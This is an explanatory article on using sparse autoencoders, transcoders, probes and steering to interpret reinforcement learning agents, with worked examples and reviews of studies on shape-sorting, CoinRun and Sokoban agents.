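# Scaling sparse autoencoders and transcoders to complex reinforcement learning agents

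## Background on reinforcement learning agents, sparse dictionaries and steering

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, its environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The resulting network, called an agent, may play chess, fly a drone or move a robot arm, although nobody wrote the rules it follows. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary networks trained to represent an agent's internal activity as a short list of active features, which a person can try to label, switch off or strengthen. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, where they can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it. With an agent, they also have to ask what the feature makes it do next and what effects that action has.

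### States, actions and values in a small game

A robot moves on a grid of cells, one of which holds a charger. The *state* is the robot's position, and an *action* is a move north, south, east or west. The robot loses 1 point for every move except the one that reaches the charger, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. The robot chooses its moves with a *policy*, a rule that assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each action.

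The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts three moves from the charger and goes straight to it has a discounted return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. For the robot that always takes a shortest path, the values at one, two and three moves from the charger are 10, 8 and 6.2. A state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the value at three moves is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The same calculation can be used to compare actions. Two moves from the charger, a step towards it is worth 8, while a step away is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 =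 4.58. Both steps give an immediate reward of −1, so a robot with γ = 0 would have no reason to prefer either. A robot that wanders would have lower values in the same cells, because value depends on the policy as well as the state.

For a grid this small, a table with one entry per state and action is enough. There are too many possible camera images to list in a table, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Each layer of the network turns its input into a vector of numbers, called the layer's *activation*. If the policy avoids walls, some activation between the input and the action scores must carry the information that a wall is near. Researchers would like to find that information in the activations.

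### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation, is often hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain such neurons by *superposition*, meaning that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then has a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

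The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses three colours, represented by arrows of equal length that point to 3, 11 and 7 o'clock on a clock face. Red is (1, 0), green is (−½, 0.87) and blue is (−½, −0.87). The first neuron's value rises with red and falls with green and with blue, so that value alone cannot identify the colour. A better readout measures how far the activation points along each arrow and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

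| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Along red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readout is exact. With two, it returns the right features at half their strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when there is no colour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔) both produce the activation (⅓, 0). If no more than two features are active at once, the activation determines the colour.

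Superposition is therefore useful when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

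Recovering features from superposition depends as much on the ReLU as on sparsity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of two on-off features stored in a single number, as the first minus the second. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is active, which is about 95% for p = 0.05. The survey also shows that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two features at right angles in two dimensions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

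### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It takes an activation x with d numbers, converts it into a code f with m numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the code:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder; E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. Each of the m entries is a *feature*, and together they form the *dictionary*. Row i of E determines how strongly feature i activates. Column i of D is the direction that the feature writes back. The number of features m, the *width*, is usually larger than d, which gives features in superposition room to separate. Training minimises

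L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

over activations recorded while the agent acts. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The average number active on one input is the *sparsity level*, or L0.

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that good reconstruction alone does not give a dense code's coordinates a stable meaning, because the code can usually be rotated into another that reconstructs the activation equally well. The penalty distinguishes between most of these codes. However, doubling a column of D and halving the matching strength lowers the penalty without changing x̂, so implementations commonly hold the columns at a fixed length.

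A popular alternative replaces the ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses the sparsity level directly and needs no penalty. Another variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every entry below a threshold. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a program examines the inputs on which a feature is active and gives it a *concept*, a human description such as "wall to the east".

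### Encoding, decoding and ablation by hand

Suppose that one layer of the charger robot produces just two numbers, and that an SAE with three features has these directions:

- (1, 0) for "charger far to the east";
- (0, 1) for "wall to the east";
- (−0.6, −0.8) for "charger in the next cell east".

Suppose the rows of E equal these directions, every entry of b is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.1. The robot stands beside a wall with the charger somewhere beyond it, and the activation is x = (2, 1).

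The encoder computes 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 for the first feature and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the second. It computes −1.2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −2.1 for the third, which the ReLU turns into 0. The code is (1.9, 0.9, 0).

The decoder computes x̂ = 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 0.9). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, so the loss is 0.30.

*Ablation* sets a feature's contribution to zero. Suppose the robot is choosing between east and north, the next layer computes a score s = x₁ − 3x₂, and the robot moves east with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The probability of moving east is 0.27 on the original activation, where s = −1, and 0.31 on the reconstruction. Ablating the wall feature changes the reconstruction to (1.9, 0), which raises s to 1.9 and the probability to 0.87.

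That last figure should be compared with 0.31, because substituting the reconstruction alone had already shifted the policy slightly. Another option is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This gives (2, 0.1) and a probability of 0.85.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder describes what a layer does with it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs on the MLP sublayers of language models, the blocks of densely active neurons that process each position separately. The encoder and decoder have the same form as before, but the decoder now has to predict the sublayer's output from the sublayer's input:

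L = ‖MLP(x) − (Df + c)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders differ only in the target they are trained to predict. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats both as one optimisation problem with different pairs of input and target, and covers variants that span several layers in the same way.

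The change of target makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. Suppose an SAE feature for Polish surnames sits before an MLP sublayer, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps activate a feature after the sublayer. The experiment can't establish whether English surnames would do the same, because the sublayer's response varies with the input. Between transcoder features in two different layers, the direct contribution at a given position is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder row. A strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 add 1 to the later feature's input. The strength varies with the input, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it describes the connection in general.

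This holds only insofar as the transcoder imitates the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer with the transcoder and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They also rated 50 features from each kind of dictionary, without knowing which dictionary each came from, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The difference is small and comes from a language model, so it is weak evidence about agents.

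### Steering

*Steering* changes a feature's strength, or adds its direction, while the agent runs. In the basic form the experimenter adds a multiple α of the feature's decoder direction dᵢ to the activation:

x → x + αdᵢ

In an open cell, the charger robot has x = (2, 0) and moves east with probability 0.88. Adding the wall direction with α = 1 changes x to (2, 1) and lowers the probability to 0.27, so the robot now avoids a wall that does not exist. Other edits instead set the strength to a chosen value. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) hold it at a large value while a robot arm moves.

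Ablation and steering support different conclusions. Zhao notes that if ablating a feature removes a behaviour, the feature was necessary for that behaviour on the inputs tested. If steering with the feature's direction produces the behaviour, the feature can be sufficient in that context, though the edit may have bypassed the computation that would normally activate it. Either edit can also produce activations that never occurred in training, and the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

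Steering is also harder to interpret when feature directions overlap, because adding one feature's direction can change the strength of another. When the charger is in the next cell, with x = (−1.2, −1.6), the third feature, which represents the charger, has strength 1.9 and the robot moves east with probability 0.97. Adding the wall direction with α = 1 gives (−1.2, −0.6). The wall feature stays at zero, but the charger feature drops to 1.1 and the probability of moving east to 0.65. An experimenter who looked only at the robot's behaviour would conclude that the robot had reacted to a wall, when the edit had weakened its representation of the charger.

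### What makes an environment complex

In the charger game, an experimenter can list everything the agent might need to represent. The game in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is similar. The agent sorts coloured shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, which it has to work out from accepted and rejected moves. This requires memory, but the experimenters know both rules and can label every decision with one of four shapes and one of four buckets. For work with dictionaries, an environment becomes complex as it departs from these conditions, which it can do in six ways.

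Image input gives the network much more to represent. In the robot policies that Ahmed and colleagues study, a layer produces a separate vector for each patch of the camera image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. Most of these vectors are for image patches, so the dictionary must be wide enough to have features left for the words and actions.

An agent needs *memory* when it sees only part of the state. In one of Bista's examples, a drone cannot observe where its users will move and may have to rely on its history. A feature can then track something absent from the current frame, and a person who labels features by looking at frames will miss it.

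Long horizons weaken the link between one decision and the outcome. Ahmed and colleagues note that robot policies fail even under familiar conditions because small action errors compound over many steps. An edit that barely changes one action can therefore change the whole episode. Other agents add uncertainty, since an opponent or partner may respond to the edited behaviour in ways that don't appear in any recorded episode.

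*Continuous actions* make the effect of an edit harder to measure. The charger robot has four moves, so one can list their probabilities before and after an edit. A robot arm has a continuous range of possible motions at every step, so the experimenter must decide which differences in motion count as an effect.

The last property, and probably the hardest to work around, is *the lack of a list of correct concepts*. Ahmed and colleagues check features against concepts chosen in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". This is sensible, but it covers only the concepts people thought to include. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also cautions that a policy's representations need not form clean, transferable abstractions. A feature without a label may be an artefact of training the dictionary, or it may represent something that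 the agent uses but people have no word for.

### Three questions about a dictionary

Anyone who trains a sparse dictionary on a complex reinforcement learning agent has to choose how many features to use, and judge whether to trust them and whether editing them has the intended effect.

The size of a layer does not determine how many features it represents. In the five-feature experiment of Elhage and colleagues, two dimensions represented two, four or five features, depending only on how sparse the features were. Nobody knows how many features a real agent represents. A narrow dictionary has to merge some of them. A wide one may split a single feature over several entries, or contain *dead features*, which never activate on the data examined.

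A low training loss does not guarantee that a dictionary has learned the right features. Tang and colleagues prove that a dictionary with more entries than there are true features can reach zero loss on a simplified objective without recovering any of them. Training can also stall at a poor solution. In their smallest example, the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has two entries. One entry activates for both features and outputs (½, ½) each time, while the other never activates. The loss is 1, although zero is achievable, and the gradient is zero, so training makes no further progress. Good evaluation scores do not fully establish that the features are right either. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

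An edit's effect on one decision is only partial evidence of its effect on behavior. Ablating the wall feature raised the charger robot's probability of moving east from 0.31 to 0.87. The experimenter has to run the whole episode to find out whether the robot then finds a way around the wall or pushes against it until time runs out, because that depends on all its later decisions.

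## What a sparse autoencoder shows in a simple environment

Tan and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations of their shape-sorting agent, which plays the Game of Hidden Rules, and compared the features with concepts chosen beforehand. Many features match those concepts, but the best-looking score is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment also does not establish whether the features affect what the agent does.

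### The game and the agent

Each episode starts with nine objects on a board. The agent assigns one object at a time to a bucket. An accepted object disappears, while a rejected one stays and the rejection becomes part of the agent's history. The hidden rule, which stays the same for the whole episode, is one of these two:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
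| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules differ for every shape, so an agent that makes a move allowed by one of them learns from the response which rule is active. The agent also observes colour and position, which are irrelevant under both rules, and has to learn to ignore them.

The policy is a transformer with six layers, eight attention heads and 256-dimensional activations. Its input is the current board and up to eight earlier boards with their moves and outcomes. The policy builds each move in three steps, choosing the object's horizontal coordinate, then its vertical coordinate, then the bucket. The autoencoder takes the activations at these steps as input.

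In the first stage of training, the network imitated successful moves generated by a scripted program. By the end of this stage, it selected a real object 99.97% of the time but chose the same bucket as the program only 57.6% of the time, so it had learned the format of a move better than how to infer the rule. The network then trained for 10,000 episodes with advantage actor-critic, in which a second output, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and actions that turn out better than this estimate become more likely. The weights stayed fixed during the episodes used for analysis, so any change of strategy within an episode must come from the history in the input.

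The best strategy is to follow one rule until a rejection and then switch. The first guess is wrong in half the episodes and leads to one rejection each time, so the ideal error rate is 0.5/9, or about 0.056 rejections per object. The recorded episodes fit this strategy. In one episode with rule 1 active, the agent puts a triangle in bucket 2, is rejected, then puts a triangle in bucket 3 and continues under rule 1. When rule 2 is active, the same default choice succeeds immediately. Tan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and report no measured error rate to compare with 0.056.

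### Training and scoring the dictionary

The autoencoder's loss has one more term than the standard version:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) + 0.1‖G(f) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the list of scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities, and G is a linear layer that predicts those scores from the code f. The extra term pushes the dictionary to keep information about the action even where it barely improves the reconstruction. The paper doesn't state the dictionary's width, but it describes a feature numbered 8,720, so the dictionary must be at least 34 times as wide as the activation.

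The concepts are the four shapes and four buckets that the agent can select. Four quantities measure how well the features match a concept c, such as "the agent chooses bucket 2":

- The *precision* of feature j is P(c | fⱼ > 0), the share of its active decisions on which the concept is present.
- For a threshold τ, the *feature group* contains every feature with a precision of at least τ. Its *recall* is P(some feature in the group is active | c).
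- The *nAUC*, or normalised area under the curve, is the average recall as τ runs from 0.30 to 0.98: nAUC = (1/0.68) ∫ Recall(τ) dτ.
- The *group precision* is P(c | some feature in the group is active).

On 10,000 held-out activations, Tan and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Concepts | nAUC | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
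| Buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

### Why perfect recall is weaker than it sounds

Each bucket's group is active whenever the agent chooses that bucket, but the agent chooses that bucket only about half the time the group is active. This can happen even though every feature in the group has a precision of at least 0.8. Suppose the agent chooses bucket 2 on 100 decisions and another bucket on 300. Ten features are each active on 40 of the bucket-2 decisions and 10 of the others, so each has a precision of 0.8. If the features together cover all 100 bucket-2 decisions and their incorrect activations don't overlap, the group is active on those 100 decisions and 100 others, which gives it a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

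High recall alone is also easy to achieve. A feature that was active on every decision would have a recall of 1 and, if the agent used the buckets equally often, a precision of 0.25. The bucket groups' precision of 0.513 is about twice that. Under the same assumption, a bucket group would be active on 49% of all decisions, including nearly a third of those for other buckets. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, accounts for both kinds of error. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is about 0.75 for shapes and 0.68 for buckets, the reverse of their order by recall.

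The bucket features' nAUC of 1.000 means that recall stays near 1 at almost every threshold up to 0.98. Raising the threshold only removes features from the group, which can only reduce false alarms, so a stricter bucket group would have a precision of at least 0.513, and possibly much higher. The paper reports group precision only at a threshold of 0.8.

A more basic worry is that the bucket test may be too easy. The network selects the bucket from one of the activations the autoencoder receives, and the extra loss term trains the code to predict that bucket. A comparison with another dictionary would show how much of the score comes from the agent's own representation.

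Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) made such comparisons in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, using transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. Their concepts were facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each fact, they selected the features with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games, predicted the fact whenever any of those features was active, and scored the predictions by F1 on another 1,000 games. The best chess dictionary scored 0.85, a dictionary trained on the same network with random weights scored 0.01, and a *linear probe* (a linear classifier trained on labelled activations) scored 0.98. When they used only the single best feature for each fact, the scores were 0.48, 0.11 and 0.98 respectively. A group of features can therefore recover the board well even though few of them match a fact on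 their own.

Even these controls need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues report a board reconstruction score of 0.52 at a layer where probes find little information about the board, because the score included pieces still on their starting squares. It is also useful to compare autoencoder features with the agent's own units. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), autoencoder features for actions had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than the network's existing channels.

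### Correlation without an edit

Tan and colleagues ran their autoencoder only on saved activations and did not edit any features, so all their evidence about the features is correlational, though some of it is suggestive. One feature is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time and is correct only under rule 2, so the feature is consistent with the agent's default guess of rule 2. Feature 8,720 is active when the agent successfully puts a square in bucket 2, as rule 1 requires. These descriptions are based on each feature's 64 strongest activations and may not hold for weaker ones.

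The circle feature might represent a guess about the rule that leads the agent to choose bucket 1, or it might equally reflect a choice the network has already made by other means. The recorded data fit both accounts, and the eight scored concepts can't distinguish them because they are all parts of the chosen action. Editing the feature could distinguish them. If ablating it at the start of an episode made the agent open with rule 1, the feature would be contributing to the guess. Strengthening it after a rejection would test whether the agent returns to a rule that the feedback has already excluded.

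Such tests are useful because a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and used linear probes to read the board from the last layer. They then computed the direction of change in the activation that would reduce the probe's error, and the direction that would improve the predicted move. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 is a right angle. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted board has no causal role in most of the models' predictions. The measurement covers only the last layer, so earlier layers may still use the board.

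### What harder environments take away

Eight concepts were enough to score the Game of Hidden Rules agent. Chess requires 768 just to describe which piece is on which square, and Karvonen and colleagues had to use their own judgement to choose strategic concepts, such as pins.

The experimenters also knew the best strategy in the Game of Hidden Rules, so they could tell a reasonable first guess from a mistake. Nobody has a comparable standard for most chess positions. If a feature is active before a strong network makes a strange move, an observer may not know whether the feature is part of an error or a good plan.

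There are many possible boards, but the agent makes only three kinds of decision about the rule: an opening guess, a switch after a rejection, and a move once the rule is known. A sample of 10,000 activations can contain many examples of each, whereas in a long game the situation that matters may occur only once.

Finally, anyone can watch a rejected triangle go to a different bucket on the next move. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a small project, shows how easily this kind of check can fail. Two cooperating agents on a 9-by-7 grid had to reach separate goals through three corridors. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor with an F1 of 0.344 at the start, which is chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's direction to the memory slightly changed the next action's probabilities but not the agent's longer-run behaviour.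 The immediate change was larger than the effect of a random direction for only one corridor.

The project then moved to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The agents' networks compress the board into 64 numbers, which no longer correspond to places on it. Adding a direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the experimenter couldn't tell which dish the agent was responding to or where that dish was supposed to be. The project used probes, but a dictionary feature with the same effect would be just as hard to explain.

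### The diversity hypothesis

Harder environments may also make interpretable features more likely to form. The *diversity hypothesis* holds that such features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. An agent trained on thousands of game levels has to recognise the objects they share, because it can't memorise them as it could a few fixed levels.

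The hypothesis came from a 2020 study of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The researchers used *attribution*, which divides the agent's value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. They scaled all the activations together from zero to their actual values, averaged the estimate's sensitivity to each activation along the way, and multiplied that average by the activation's actual value. These contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when all the activations are zero. Grouping contributions that tended to occur together gave directions for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

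Unlike the Game of Hidden Rules study, this one tested its features by editing the network. Removing the buzzsaw direction from the next layer's input raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% over 10,000 levels and barely changed other failures. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited agent must have had some other way to detect them.

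To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained two agents on each of several numbers of levels, and two of them rated the features of every agent. These are the averages for four of those numbers:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The rise is large, but the ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

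### Later evidence on diversity

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun, in which the levels varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate. The agents had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level during training, so researchers could easily mislabel a feature that is active near coins in such an agent.

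Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. Both results concern behaviour rather than ratings of features, but they fit the hypothesis's claim about level of abstraction, which is that the training data must vary in the respect that the concept describes.

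More data of the same general kind may not make a model's units easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers on nine image models, some trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. Neither larger datasets nor larger models made the units easier to interpret. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. However, the study concerns single units in image classifiers, and a larger dataset is not necessarily more varied in the relevant way.

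Results from board games are mixed on whether varied training improves what a model learns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that an Othello model trained on synthetic games recovered more of the game's structure than one trained on championship games. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials against a model trained on 10 million random games and in under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games. But when play began with 60 random moves, the rate against the model trained on human games rose to 86%, so much of its apparent reliability depended on familiar positions.

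The best theoretical support comes from *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024), which studies a network that receives noisy observations of a hidden point and must say on which side of each of several boundaries the point lies. Each boundary is a separate task, and the ideal answer is a probability that reveals the point's distance from the boundary. In a plane, the distances from two lines that cross are enough to locate the point. The paper proves that with at least as many suitable boundaries as dimensions, an optimal network must encode an estimate of the point, and that with common output functions a linear readout can approximately recover it. The observations must be noisy, because without noise the probabilities become 0 or 1 and no longer reveal the distances.

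Their experiments use supervised learning, and a quantity that a linear readout can recover may not appear as a single dictionary feature. The Game of Hidden Rules would allow a direct test of the diversity hypothesis with a reinforcement learning agent. There are 24 ways to assign four shapes to four different buckets, and Tan and colleagues used two. An agent can memorise two assignments, which would likely produce features such as "circle to bucket 1 at the start". If the hypothesis is right, training on more of the 24 should produce features for the evidence about each shape. Experimenters could score these features against the history of accepted and rejected moves.

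## Deciding whether a sparse dictionary is needed

Tan and colleagues named all eight of their concepts in advance, so they could have tested for each one with a linear probe, which takes much less compute to train than a dictionary. Looking at the network's own units one at a time to see what activates them takes even less. A dictionary is worth training only if it finds something that these methods miss. The best evidence on this comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, because researchers have tried all three methods on the same network.

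### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied Sokoban agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The state of each layer is a stack of 32 grids, called *channels*. Each channel holds one number for each square of the board, so you can display it as a picture of the board.

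The agent was trained without a simulator in which to try out moves, but it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that it uses the time to plan, though behaviour alone can't show whether it does.

### Probing for a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact is one of the four directions or "never". The labels can be read from the rest of the episode, so they need no manual annotation.

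A probe that reads the network's 32 activations for one square needs only 160 weights. To check that the probes were not computing the plan themselves, Bush's team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did much worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probe considerably but barely helped the activation probe. The network therefore stores its plans for a square in that square's activations.

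The team then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. A probe has one weight vector for each value. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction where the long route began. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes. These are the success rates:

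| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. This is easy in a level with only two routes, because any edit that spoils the short route leaves only the long one. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the results for the third layer are strong.

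These levels were handmade and simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports tests of a separately trained DRC on hard levels, with a more precise edit. If h is the activation and p the probe's weight vector, the edit is

h → h + max(0, α − h·p) p/‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output, h·p, to a chosen value α. It does nothing if the output is already that high. The researchers trained probes for four concepts and measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended:

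| Concept | Probe's F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if the agent followed any of the three alternative directions. The researchers added it because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have left a box stuck.

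The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing along its direction has almost no effect. Either the network hardly uses this information to choose its moves, or it reads the information from a different direction. A probe can also predict well by reading something other than the concept it is named after. One probe explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the agent's value estimate, but the researchers suspect it was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on.

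The main limitation of a probe is that it can only test a guess. The researchers looked for signs that the network compares several plans by their value and found none. They have low confidence that the network doesn't compare plans, since it might do so by some quantity they didn't think to probe.

### Reading the plan from the channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network, inspected all 96 of its channels directly, and could label 75. In 59, which they call *path channels*, activity on a square represents a future move from that square. For example, when a "box right" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

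To test the labels, they erased the state a group of channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing this state in the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the team also tested a random 37 of them, and the share of levels solved fell by 41.3%.

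They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case figures for probes. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to probes giving weight to any channel that correlates with the label, including channels that have no effect on the action.

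Looking at the channels also showed how the network handles two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the second push in a separate long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. The probes could not have found this because the labels that Bush and colleagues used record only the next push off each square.

Once the team knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the weights that connect them. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others put negative values at walls, and these values spread back along the path and erase it. On boards much larger than those used in training, the paths faded before they joined up. Multiplying the weights that maintain the state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas it had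 failed on those larger than 15 by 15 before the change.

The labels are less certain than these successes suggest. The team tried to predict each channel's activity from the board and the future moves. For the 29 path channels that combine several directions, the average correlation was 48.0%, not much higher than the 40.2% for the channels they couldn't label. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the prediction was linear. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar channels.

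### A sparse autoencoder on the same network

The researchers behind *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* also trained SAEs on the 32 numbers for each square, with widths from 512 to 2,048. Every interpretable feature they found already had a channel of its own. These are F1 scores for some of the concepts:

| Concept | Single channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
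| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Target squares | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Solved targets | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |

The comparison slightly favours the channel. The dictionary's feature for "left" has higher precision than the channel (96.1% against 85.5%) but much lower recall (63.2% against 84.6%). That would happen if the dictionary had split "left" into several narrower features, in which case a group of them might have matched the channel. More seriously, the researchers selected features by looking for patterns they recognised, so they could not have discovered features for anything unfamiliar, and discovering those is the main reason to train a dictionary.

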